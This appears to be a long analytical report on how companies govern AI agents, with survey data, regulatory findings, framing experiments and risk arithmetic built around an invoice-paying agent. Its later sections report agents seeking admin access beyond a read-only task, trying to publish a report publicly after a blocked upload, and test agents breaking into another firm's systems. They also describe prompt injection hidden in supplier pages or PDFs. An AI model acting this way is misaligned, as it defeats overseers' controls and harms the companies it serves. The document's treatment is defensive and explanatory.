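In a study published in June, IBM (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and territories between January and April. Seventy percent said teams across the business were deploying technology faster than IT could track. Two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Chris Pesola, chief information officer of the engineering company Roush, is relaxed about technology that staff adopt without approval. Pesola does not plan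 to eliminate it, but wants to be able to see it and help the teams that use it.

Respondents estimated that their organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year. IBM defined an incident as an unintended or harmful occurrence that a person had to correct, so one could be as small as an invoice filed under the wrong account. About 17% took more than four hours to contain, or roughly nine a year at the average company. Of these serious incidents, 37% exposed data or breached security, and 33% caused failures that spread to other systems. If the estimates are roughly right, many business units have already seen an agent do something they didn't want, even if their managers don't call it an incident. But technology executives can count only the incidents they hear about, and 70% of them said they couldn't keep track.

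Many employees now build agents themselves. EY found that two-thirds of companies allow this in some form, and that 60% of those have formal, organisation-wide policies for it. About a quarter of all the companies surveyed therefore let staff build or deploy agents without such a policy. Half of companies said they lacked a high level of visibility into how employees use agents. A finance analyst who connects an agent to the supplier mailbox to save a few hours probably thinks of it as a better spreadsheet macro. The analyst doesn't request approval, and their manager may never hear of it.

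Business leaders can see control functions as an obstacle. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* describes another IBM and Oxford Economics study, conducted from April to June 2026, of 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI. In that study, 48% said agents act across workflows in their organisations, and 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. A delay can mean that a control is working, but it can also mean that a form sat in a queue for weeks, which gives a manager with a deadline good reason to look for a way around the form.

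Who owns the result when an agent gets something wrong is much less settled than who leads on AI.

| Survey | What respondents were asked | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Protiviti, late 2025 | Which executives are accountable for the success of AI transformation (several answers allowed) | Chief executive, 63% |
| BCG, March 2026 | Who actually sets AI-related strategic decisions | Chief executive, according to 47% of chief executives |
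| IBM, September 2026 | Which role has responsibility for adverse outcomes from AI agents | Chief information or technology officer, 17% |

Of the executives in IBM's survey, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but no executive role received even a fifth of the answers on who is responsible when an agent does harm. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and answers are more spread out when a survey asks about something narrower. Suppose the paying agent sends money to the wrong supplier. The finance department set its payment limit, the technology department gave it an account, and an outside company built it. Each can blame the others, and having a committee for AI risk doesn't settle which of them should have noticed the mistake.

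Executives also disagree about legal liability. In the same survey, 20% thought the company using a system and the system's vendor should share liability for significant harm proportionally, 19% wanted a regulatory framework that does not adequately exist yet, and 14% would hold the vendor liable.

### Risk, compliance and audit

Surveys rarely ask compliance officers or internal auditors what they think an agent is. The most useful evidence about them comes from a review of company practices by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026), which supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025, APRA examined how a selected group of the largest ones were adopting AI, and in April 2026 it wrote to the whole industry about the weaknesses it had found.

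All of the firms were using AI, and many were trialling or introducing it in software engineering, insurance claims sorting, loan processing and customer interactions. APRA found that boards were strongly interested in what AI could do for productivity and customers, but many were still developing the technical literacy they needed for *effective challenge*, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get something changed. These boards relied too heavily on vendor presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations.

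APRA's best-known observation is that firms tended to treat AI risk as "just another technology". This is a more basic mistake than treating an agent as a prediction service. The differences that APRA says firms missed include the characteristics of predictive systems, the way models adapt, bias, and privacy, so some firms had apparently not learned how to manage prediction services, let alone agents. They managed AI like a new payroll system, testing it before launch and then largely leaving it alone. APRA found weak monitoring of systems after deployment, and weak controls over changing and retiring them. Treating AI as a prediction service would be an improvement for these firms, because they would at least check its accuracy every quarter.

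The clearest agent-specific gap APRA found was in identity and access management, which companies use to decide who can log in to each system and what they can do there. Firms had not yet adjusted these controls to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents". The controls were developed for employees, who have a manager, take on one job at a time and lose their accounts when they leave. An agent has no manager unless the company names one. It can use its permissions thousands of times in a night, and it may keep them long after the project that needed them has ended. The company may also have no record of which accounts its agents hold.

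Staff were also using company AI tools outside approved controls. APRA supported encouraging employees to experiment, but thought firms had done little to match the experiments to their risk appetite. In many cases, firms relied on written policy or on checks that find problems afterwards, without technical restrictions to prevent them. Prevention matters more with agents than with chat assistants, because someone can delete a bad draft, but finding an agent's improper payment at the end of the month won't bring the money back.

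APRA saw that audit methods lagged too. Firms relied on point-in-time checks and samples, which suit systems that stay the same. An auditor might test forty invoices the paying agent processed in March and find no errors. If the vendor updates the underlying model in April, or a large supplier changes its invoice layout, the March result is no longer good evidence of what the agent does. Few firms had the continuous monitoring that would catch this. Many internal audit and risk teams also lacked the specialist skills and tools to examine AI, particularly where it involved agents, automated decisions or code written with AI. They often reviewed a system after it was already in use.

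Firms' oversight of their AI suppliers was also weak. Some firms depended heavily on one provider for many uses of AI, and few had shown they could switch. Contracts often lacked specific terms on audit rights, model updates or incident reporting. Because suppliers increasingly build AI into other software, firms could not always see which models they relied on. APRA now expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, to assign ownership of each system from design to retirement, and to keep people involved in high-risk decisions.

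The letter is stronger evidence than any of the surveys, because APRA examined firms' arrangements itself and doesn't sell advice. But APRA chose the firms, and it reports what "many", "some" or "few" of them did without giving numbers. The letter was meant to get the industry to fix weaknesses, so APRA had little reason to say much about firms that manage agents well. The firms it examined were large financial companies with professional risk departments. Smaller companies and those in less regulated industries are probably further behind, though nobody seems to have examined them as closely.

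### Who pays for the surveys

The firms behind the surveys generally sell help with the problem they report. BCG, EY, PwC, Protiviti and Deloitte advise companies on AI, and IBM sells software to control it. This affects which questions they ask and which answers they headline, though it doesn't make their numbers false. IBM reports that organisations that build control into their AI systems have 18% higher operating margins than those relying on manual governance, and run 16 times as many agents. EY links real-time monitoring to revenue growth. Protiviti, whose respondents judged their own returns, found that 63% of companies with high returns from AI discuss it at every board meeting, against 13% of those with low returns. None of these comparisons shows that governance caused the better results, because a profitable, well-run company can also afford good controls and software and make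 time for longer board meetings.

Some headline figures also rest on small samples. A press release from EY's Singapore office announced that 90% of leaders were considering agentic AI but only half understood the risks. EY (2025) surveyed 975 executives, 30 of them in Singapore. According to the release, 53% of the Singapore respondents had moderate to strong controls against threats to their AI systems. That is 16 people, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

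A more serious problem is that executives are describing their own companies, and they know what a responsible company is supposed to say. For each of the ten responsible-AI measures listed in EY's autumn survey, fewer than 2% of respondents said they had no plans to adopt it. When nearly everyone gives the approved answer, we learn little about what companies do. As a rough check, an earlier round of the same research, EY (2025), reported in June that nearly three-quarters of companies had integrated AI into initiatives across the organisation, while only a third had responsible controls for their current models. It also found that chief executives were more concerned about AI risks than other executives were, which is consistent with chief executives' complaints to BCG that boards are in a hurry.

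Most executives now talk about AI agents, and large majorities say they set limits on them or govern them separately. Controls lag behind what executives say, most clearly at the Australian firms, where the people responsible for access and audit had not caught up with the systems their companies were introducing. Some directors probably underestimate what an agent can do in a company's accounts, while others, if their chief executives are right, expect too much of it.

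A more direct study could be small. Researchers could ask a finance director and the audit committee's chair what the company's payables agent can do without approval, then compare their answers with the agent's actual permissions. A wrong answer would be far better evidence of a faulty mental model than a preference for the word "tool" or "coworker". Researchers could later check whether companies with more wrong answers lost more money.

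## Does thinking of AI as a colleague improve oversight?

The word a manager uses for an AI agent could affect how carefully staff check its work and whom they blame when it pays the wrong supplier, even though the word doesn't show what the manager knows about the agent. Researchers began to test this in 2026. Only one experiment seems to have measured whether managers find fewer errors when they think an AI colleague made them, and its results are less clear than the headlines suggest.

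### Four comparisons

Most managers have never supervised an AI agent, so they compare it with something they already know how to manage. They would probably check different things about the agent that pays invoices depending on which comparison they used.

| The manager compares the agent with | They will probably check | They may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| A tool, such as a spreadsheet | Whether each result is right before they use it | What the software does when nobody is using it |
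| An employee | Its duties, payment limit and supervisor | Updates to the underlying model, and faults that every copy shares |
| A legal agent, such as a broker who buys shares for a client | What authority the company gave it, and what suppliers think it can agree to | How often it misreads an invoice |
| An automated process, such as a payroll run | Tests before launch, logs and the off switch | Choices that nobody wrote down in advance |

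These entries are inferences from how companies normally manage each of these things, because nobody seems to have tested all four comparisons on the same managers. The legal comparison is useful, whether or not the law treats software as an agent, because it draws attention to outsiders. A supplier who has dealt with the paying agent for months may reasonably think it can agree to a higher price, even if the finance director never gave it that power.

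BCG argues that agents are partly like tools, which a company owns and can predict, and partly like people, who act on their own and need supervision. It says companies that manage agents only as tools or only as people have trouble with decisions such as how much supervision to give up in return for autonomy.

A company's expectations of its staff may matter more than any of these comparisons. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study of workers who use AI, calls some systems "managers" even though they only make recommendations, where the organisation expected staff to follow those recommendations and justify any departure. In the healthcare cases, by contrast, clinicians evaluated and overrode the software as a normal part of their job. So if a clerk can approve a payment draft with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it, the software has more power than its permissions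 suggest.

### The case for treating agents like staff

Comparing agents to employees has one big practical advantage, because companies already know how to limit what employees can do. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), guidance for Australian boards from the law firm MinterEllison, suggests thinking of agents as a new category of "worker". It points out that no board would let people work without reporting lines, limits on their authority, performance oversight and a way to dismiss them, and it calls for companies to write equivalent role descriptions and authority tables for agents.

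Evans and colleagues also advise boards to agree on "bright lines", which are things an agent must never do on its own, such as making decisions with significant legal consequences, taking actions that affect vulnerable people, or carrying out irreversible or high-value transactions above a set sum. The paying agent, for example, might be barred from paying a new supplier or changing a supplier's bank details. The equivalent of dismissal is an off switch that people can use without specialised technical knowledge. They want companies to test the switch regularly and have a backup plan so that they can keep serving customers.

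Directors who have never thought about software permissions can follow all of this, and it leads them to ask better questions than "how accurate is it?" But much of the guidance comes from managing software. Evans and colleagues also recommend testing agents in a closed environment before launch, giving them access only to the systems they need, and setting that access to expire. They warn that suppliers may update the underlying model without notice, which doesn't happen with employees.

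### Where the comparison fails

Managers rely on employees caring about their pay, reputation and job. A clerk who sends $80,000 to the wrong account will probably be more careful next month. An agent has no job to lose. One manager told researchers in an interview about errors, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI". The agent will repeat the mistake unless someone changes its instructions, software or access.

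Copies of an agent also tend to make the same mistakes. Ten clerks will misread invoices in different ways, and one may catch what another missed, which is why many companies require two people to approve a large payment. Two copies of an agent that use the same model could easily misread the same invoice in the same way. If a company lets one copy approve another's payments, the second approval may add little protection.

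Human skills are a poor guide to an agent's skills. A manager can usually assume that an employee who can explain a complicated contract can also spot a duplicate invoice. AI systems have much more uneven abilities, so making the same assumption about an agent could be expensive.

Managers may also blame the agent for decisions that people made. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of what happens when people treat AI as humanlike, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". It also says that calls to punish a system, such as calls to delete a "rogue" chatbot, distract from the people who control it.

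### The ALEX-3 experiment

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on whether calling AI an "employee" does harm. Wiles is at Boston University, and the other researchers work for BCG's research institute. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers they surveyed, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

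About a week later, the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers received budgets, and human resources managers received job descriptions. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The drafts were identical regardless of the stated source. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers had results for 813 managers.

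Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The researchers then looked at managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | Drafts from an "AI tool" | Drafts from an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review when this could cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
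| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | about 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of their flags that were real errors. It fell by about 16% under the "AI employee" label. It didn't fall in the same way under the "human employee" label, so managers were probably reacting to the idea of an AI employee rather than to supervising someone else's work in general.

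Wiles explains in PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually blame Steve. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that one manager's organisation has an agent named Kevin, and when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

The result is plausible but fragile. If 23% of the 813 managers had agents on their charts, the subgroup contained about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the outcomes but doesn't mention splitting managers by their company's chart, and the full analysis plan isn't public. Companies with agents on their charts also tend to be larger than the others, and more of them are in technology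 and finance. The researchers checked whether company size, industry or managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did.

The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. The researchers told managers that they had "recently started using" the tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a colleague's work less closely after six months. Time on the team can't be the whole explanation, though, because the human Alex had also been there for six months.

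Much of the press coverage left out these limits. Fortune (2026) wrote that the practice was making human employees worse at their jobs. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers described AI as an employee, but omits that this applied only to a minority of the managers. The figures in the table come from a March draft, and HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that a new version appeared in July.

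The low scores under every label may matter more to a board. Managers reviewing work from an "AI tool" averaged only 0.48, partly because they had little time. A company that relies on busy managers to catch errors in AI drafts has a weak control, whatever it calls the software. The experiment tested only the review of drafts, so it can't show what happens when an agent has already acted, for example by sending a payment.

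### Who gets the blame

Other recent experiments suggest that people assign blame partly according to how much freedom they think the AI had. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI system that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. They varied who had chosen the goal and the method. Just over 50 people judged each version, rating blame from 0 to 100.

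| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

The paying agent is in the middle row because the company tells it to pay valid invoices and it works out how. If managers react as these participants did, they will tend to blame the agent even if nobody has given it a name or job title.

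*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a different setting. In four studies with about 300 to 600 participants each, participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Some read that a person's teammate was an AI system, and others that it was human. Participants assigned the person 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was AI, even when they were judging themselves. The researchers did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four.

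This conflicts with the ALEX-3 results, where managers with agents on their organization charts took less responsibility for the AI employee's drafts than for the human employee's. The difference might come from how much autonomy people think the AI has. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants thought the AI had little autonomy, so they held the person responsible. Giving an agent a job title and a place on the chart may lead managers to think it has a lot of autonomy. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

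Blaming the AI doesn't necessarily help the company that uses it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm, such as a loss of data. Of these, 36% put some of the fault on the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again.

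Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the company that provided the system, but it often went to the victim or the user. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation method. A company that buys an agent from a vendor could be in the user's position.

### Reliable software gets less attention

People trusted machines too much long before anyone described software as a colleague. In the 1990s, psychologists studying automation bias in aircraft cockpits found that pilots sometimes followed an automated system even when their other instruments showed it was wrong. People now have better reasons to defer to language models. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AI systems answering questions together, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both of the AI's suggestions. People sometimes dropped a correct answer for a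 wrong one, but deferring was usually sensible because they answered only a little over a third of the questions correctly on their own, while the teams got 81.7% right.

Checking becomes less rewarding as the software improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that companies may have to spend more to motivate people to oversee more reliable AI. Suppose a clerk reviews 500 payments a month made by an AI agent. If the agent gets one in 50 wrong, a careful clerk will find about ten mistakes a month. If it gets one in 5,000 wrong, there will be about one mistake every ten months, and most of the time nobody will be able to tell a careful clerk from one who approves everything.

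A company can test how well its reviewers catch errors by adding some on purpose, as Wiles and colleagues did. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bags. A finance department could put a few fake invoices into the queue each month and count how many its reviewers catch, as long as it blocks the payments.

### The case for ordinary controls

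The best-known case for controlling AI by ordinary means is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and a tool that people can and should keep control of. They say keeping control doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

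Kapoor and Narayanan's controls are familiar from other technologies and include audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-outs, such as a rule that stops all payments if the hourly total goes above a set sum. A company can use all of these without deciding how intelligent its agent is. Kapoor and Narayanan have also co-written a paper that, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent might handle 95% of invoices correctly on average but give different answers when it processes the same invoice twice, and a finance department needs to know both.

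The essay doesn't settle whether a manager should think of an AI system as a tool or as a co-worker. According to a footnote, whether either comparison helps someone with a particular system is a different question.

The journalist Derek Thompson replied in May 2026 with *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, Thompson agrees that AI's economic effects will be slow but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action, because new abilities can emerge that even developers don't know about. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such action has serious downsides, and that governments should put more effort into making society resilient to misuse. The debate is mostly about governments, but Thompson's point about unknown abilities matters to companies too, because tests before launch can only cover behaviour that somebody thought of. *AI is Not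 Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, accepts that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right about jobs, but argues that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Even if that is true, a company would still need to limit the payments its AI agent can make.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed their minds on some points. In July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework as correct unless there is a sudden break, such as AI that improves itself. By September, agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think known methods would have prevented this, but admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in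 areas such as cybersecurity. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and say that the problem of controlling more capable agents is unsolved. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) added that institutions need serious reforms.

For a board, the admission about basic precautions is the most important of these changes, because APRA found that many large financial firms hadn't yet put ordinary controls in place for agents.

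### Products that only look like agents

Some boards have the opposite problem and pay for a product that is sold as an agent but isn't one. The research firm Gartner (2025) uses the term "agent washing" for vendors' rebranding of chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents. In June 2025, it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agentic AI were real, though it didn't explain in its announcement how it counted them. It also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. Gartner based this partly on the view that models weren't mature enough to pursue complex business goals. That view is out of date, but better models don't help a company whose vendor has only relabelled an old chatbot.

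In another survey (Gartner, 2025), 45% of marketing technology leaders who were testing or using vendors' agents said the agents didn't deliver the promised business performance. The buyers' own systems may have caused some of this, since half of leaders said their organisation wasn't technically ready for agents.

Impressive demonstrations can mislead a board about how much human help an agent needs. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in their newsletter that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't said how many attempts it took or what it counted as human intervention. They still took the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little help.

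Directors can ask a vendor the same questions, and can ask to see the product process a month of the company's own invoices. If chief executives are right that boards overestimate what AI can replace, this simple check would be useful before the company cuts its payables team. It would also show whether the product needs an agent's controls, since software that only drafts replies to suppliers doesn't need a payment limit.

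### Limits from staff, tests from software

Managers can use more than one comparison. The employee comparison is most useful for deciding what an agent may do. A finance director can give an agent that makes payments a written role, a payment limit and a list of things it must never do, much as they would for a new clerk. But a clerk can read a policy and worry about breaking it, and managers can't rely on that with an agent, so the payment system itself should refuse any payment above the limit.

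Thinking of the agent as an automated process is a better guide to checking it than thinking of it as a colleague. The company should test the agent before launch, log what it does and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. An annual performance review would be far too slow. The company should also tell suppliers what the agent can and can't agree to, a task that only the legal comparison adds.

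The tool comparison is still the best one for responsibility, because people who use a tool tend to treat its mistakes as their own. Wiles and colleagues recommend making one person ultimately responsible for each agent's work, and setting review standards so that managers review work properly themselves instead of asking for a second review. A company that includes agents on its organisational chart can list the responsible person beside each one. It might also name each agent after its task, such as "invoice payments", instead of giving it a human name or job title. The evidence that such names and titles do harm is thin, but a company loses very little by avoiding them.

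## How does a company's risk profile change when AI acts?

Most large companies keep a risk register, a list of events that could cost them money or get them into trouble. Each entry usually has an estimate of how likely the event is and how much it would cost, a list of controls, and an owner. Together, the entries describe the company's *risk profile*, meaning the kinds and sizes of losses it could suffer at a given time.

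A fraud score usually comes under *model risk*, the risk of loss from decisions based on a model's wrong or misused output. An agent that pays invoices also creates *operational risk*, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Kroll, a consulting firm that sells advice on such risks, adds cyber, regulatory and reputational risk, and argues that boards misclassify agents when they treat them as a technology investment. A biased credit score can also get a bank into trouble with its regulator, so Kroll draws too sharp a line between AI that advises and AI that acts. But an agent still affects more types of risk than a fraud score does, and a company can estimate some of the changes with simple arithmetic.

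### Ten thousand invoices

Take a company that receives 10,000 invoices over 200 working hours, or 50 an hour. Its software gets 1% of them wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company €500 after it has recovered what it can. These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of holding up good invoices by mistake. The loss is then:

number of invoices × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × cost per error

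Suppose AI software makes 100 payment mistakes, each of which would cost the company €500. If the software only drafts payments and a clerk catches 80% of the mistakes, 20 wrong payments go out and the company loses €10,000. If the clerk gets tired and catches only 30%, the loss is €35,000. If an agent pays the invoices without review, all 100 wrong payments go out and the company loses €50,000.

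The software makes the same 100 mistakes whether or not a clerk checks its work. The loss grows when no one checks for errors before they take effect, or when the person checking stops looking carefully. This changes the entry for payment errors, an operational risk, in the company's risk register. A company that removes the clerk has removed a control, so it should raise its estimate of the loss even if the software is as good as before.

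A clerk who checks 50 invoices an hour spends 72 seconds on each and needs 200 hours to check all 10,000, which costs €6,000 at €30 an hour. The review is worth paying for because the clerk catches 80% of the errors, which saves €40,000. But if the software got only 0.1% of invoices wrong, its errors would cost €5,000 in total, so reviewing every invoice would cost more than it could save. The company would do better to have the clerk check only large payments and new suppliers.

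### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Most of the evidence on how well people check agents comes from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. The agent asked them for permission to run commands, and partway through each session, one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

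A clerk who caught 13.6% of the wrong invoices would only reduce the loss from €50,000 to €43,200. At 50 invoices an hour, the clerk would reach the fiftieth request within the first hour.

Payables clerks probably do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and lost nothing by approving. A clerk may have to explain a missing €80,000. Anthropic also used the study to support a product change that replaces most human approval with an automated check.

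Anthropic found that people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests in ordinary use. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. A clerk might therefore catch more bad payments by studying a short daily list of unusual ones than by approving 400 payments one at a time.

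Many people don't check individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions with the coding agent start with its permission checks switched off. In its February study of agent use, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step less practical, so people may be doing the least checking on tasks where an agent has many chances to make mistakes.

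In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests, and sometimes skipping review when rushed. A manager therefore can't assume that staff who have approved an agent's work for a year examined it and found it good.

The approval request may also be useless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A payment screen can have the same fault if it shows the supplier's name and the amount but not that the supplier's bank account changed yesterday.

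Criminals can also exploit tired reviewers, which changes the fraud entry in the risk register. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

To address this, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that, besides planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them, companies move people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI so that they keep their skills, and stop anyone from approving output they would benefit from. Under the last rule, a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on fast deliveries couldn't approve payments to the suppliers who make them.

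### Errors that add up

The 1% error rate in the example covers the whole job, but vendors may quote a rate for only one part of it, such as reading the invoice. The paying agent has to read the invoice, identify the supplier, match the order, select the bank account and send the right amount. If each of these five steps is 99% reliable, and nothing later corrects a mistake, the chance that all five go right is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. About 4.9% of the payments would then fail, and the company would lose about €245,000.

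To get the failure rate for the whole job back down to 1%, each step would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

This calculation assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. If the same badly scanned invoices cause most of the mistakes at every step, fewer payments will fail, perhaps little more than 1%. Agents can also correct themselves, for example by searching again when an order doesn't match. They are less likely to do so in work where mistakes don't show up quickly, and Reid and colleagues note that an early error in such work affects every later step.

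Errors can also pass from one agent to another. According to Kroll, ordinary software often stops when something goes wrong, while an agent may keep acting on bad information as if it were correct and pass it to the next agent. If the agent that makes payments records a delivery that never arrived, the agent that manages stock may cancel an order the factory needs. The risk register should then include lost production and misstated accounts as well as the wrong payment.

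### Speed and time to detection

Some faults affect every invoice. For example, an update might cause the agent to take each bank account number from the wrong part of the invoice, so that every payment goes to the wrong account. At 50 payments an hour and €500 each, the company would lose €25,000 an hour. The loss would be €50,000 if someone found the fault after two hours, and €1,000,000 if it took 40 hours, or one working week.

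Many risk registers rate only how likely an event is and how much it would cost. The cost of a fault in an AI agent depends heavily on how long it goes unnoticed, so the entry for system failure should also include an estimate of the time to detection.

A cap on payments to unfamiliar accounts would catch this fault, but a cap on the total paid per hour wouldn't, since the number and size of the payments would look normal. If the bank accepted only five payments an hour to unfamiliar accounts, the fault would cost at most €2,500 an hour, or €100,000 over the 40 hours, and the growing pile of blocked payments would probably make someone look much sooner. The company could also hold all payments until the end of the day, which would give it several hours to cancel them.

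EY's *How should boards respond when their AI has a 'heartbeat'* (2026) advises boards to ask management for limits on how fast and how often agents can make changes, ways to undo those changes, and an incident plan that staff have rehearsed. The "heartbeat" is a mechanism that wakes an agent at intervals to look for work, so an agent with one can keep repeating a mistake through a weekend.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

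A board that is used to prediction services will usually receive an accuracy figure. In this example the last test before each period would have given the same figure every time:

| Case | Accuracy reported | Wrong payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk catches 80% of errors | 99% | 20 | €10,000 |
| Clerk catches 30% of errors | 99% | 70 | €35,000 |
| No review | 99% | 100 | €50,000 |
| Five steps, no review or later correction | 99% for each step | 490 | €245,000 |
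| New fault, found after 2 hours | 99% before the fault | 100 | €50,000 |
| New fault, found after 40 hours | 99% before the fault | 2,000 | €1,000,000 |

The last two rows count only the payments that the fault affects. Even a new test at the end of the period wouldn't distinguish all the cases, because 100 wrong payments in 10,000 is 99% accuracy whether the errors are spread over five weeks or all happen in two hours.

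Accuracy also leaves out how bad each error is. An average loss of €500 per error could mean 100 errors of €500, or 99 errors of €100 and one of €40,100. A board might accept the first and not the second. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public complaints about agents' behaviour. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, 17.1% a real cost to recover, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. An AI model rated the complaints, nobody verified them, and people are more likely to post about a memorable disaster, so a company can't use these figures to estimate its own rate of severe errors. They suggest that a company should record the size as well as the number of its agents' errors.

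In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of reliability to use alongside accuracy. These cover whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes in its inputs, fails predictably, and keeps its failures within bounds. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Models have improved a great deal since the study came out in February, and may also have become more reliable.

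### Access and hostile instructions

An embedded agent's standing credentials change the entry for unauthorised access in a company's risk register. Kroll says that a typical company already has ten software accounts for every human one, and that agents' passwords often never change. It uses the term "ghost agents" for retired or forgotten agents whose accounts still work. Anyone who obtains the password of a ghost agent that used to make payments could use it to send money.

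Agents may also try to get more access than a task needs. Anthropic reports that one of its employees asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, but an automated check stopped it.

Refusing an agent permission for one action doesn't always stop it from trying another. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that developers design agents to look for another route when blocked, and that an agent can stay within its permissions while going well beyond its task. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated check stopped that too. A company that wants to prevent this has to block the alternatives as well, for example by giving the agent no access to public websites.

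Prompt injection changes the entries for external fraud and data breaches. Criminals have long sent false invoices to trick clerks. They can now also hide instructions for the agent, for example on a supplier's web page or in small print in a PDF. The agent may then use its legitimate access to send a confidential file or change a bank account. If personal data leaks, the regulatory entry changes too. Kroll notes that European data protection law requires companies to report a breach within 72 hours, but that tracing what happened can take far longer when dozens of agents were involved.

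The risk depends heavily on the product. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the automated check on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's comparable check on, and 19.03% succeeded with full access and no check. OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison may already have been out of date.

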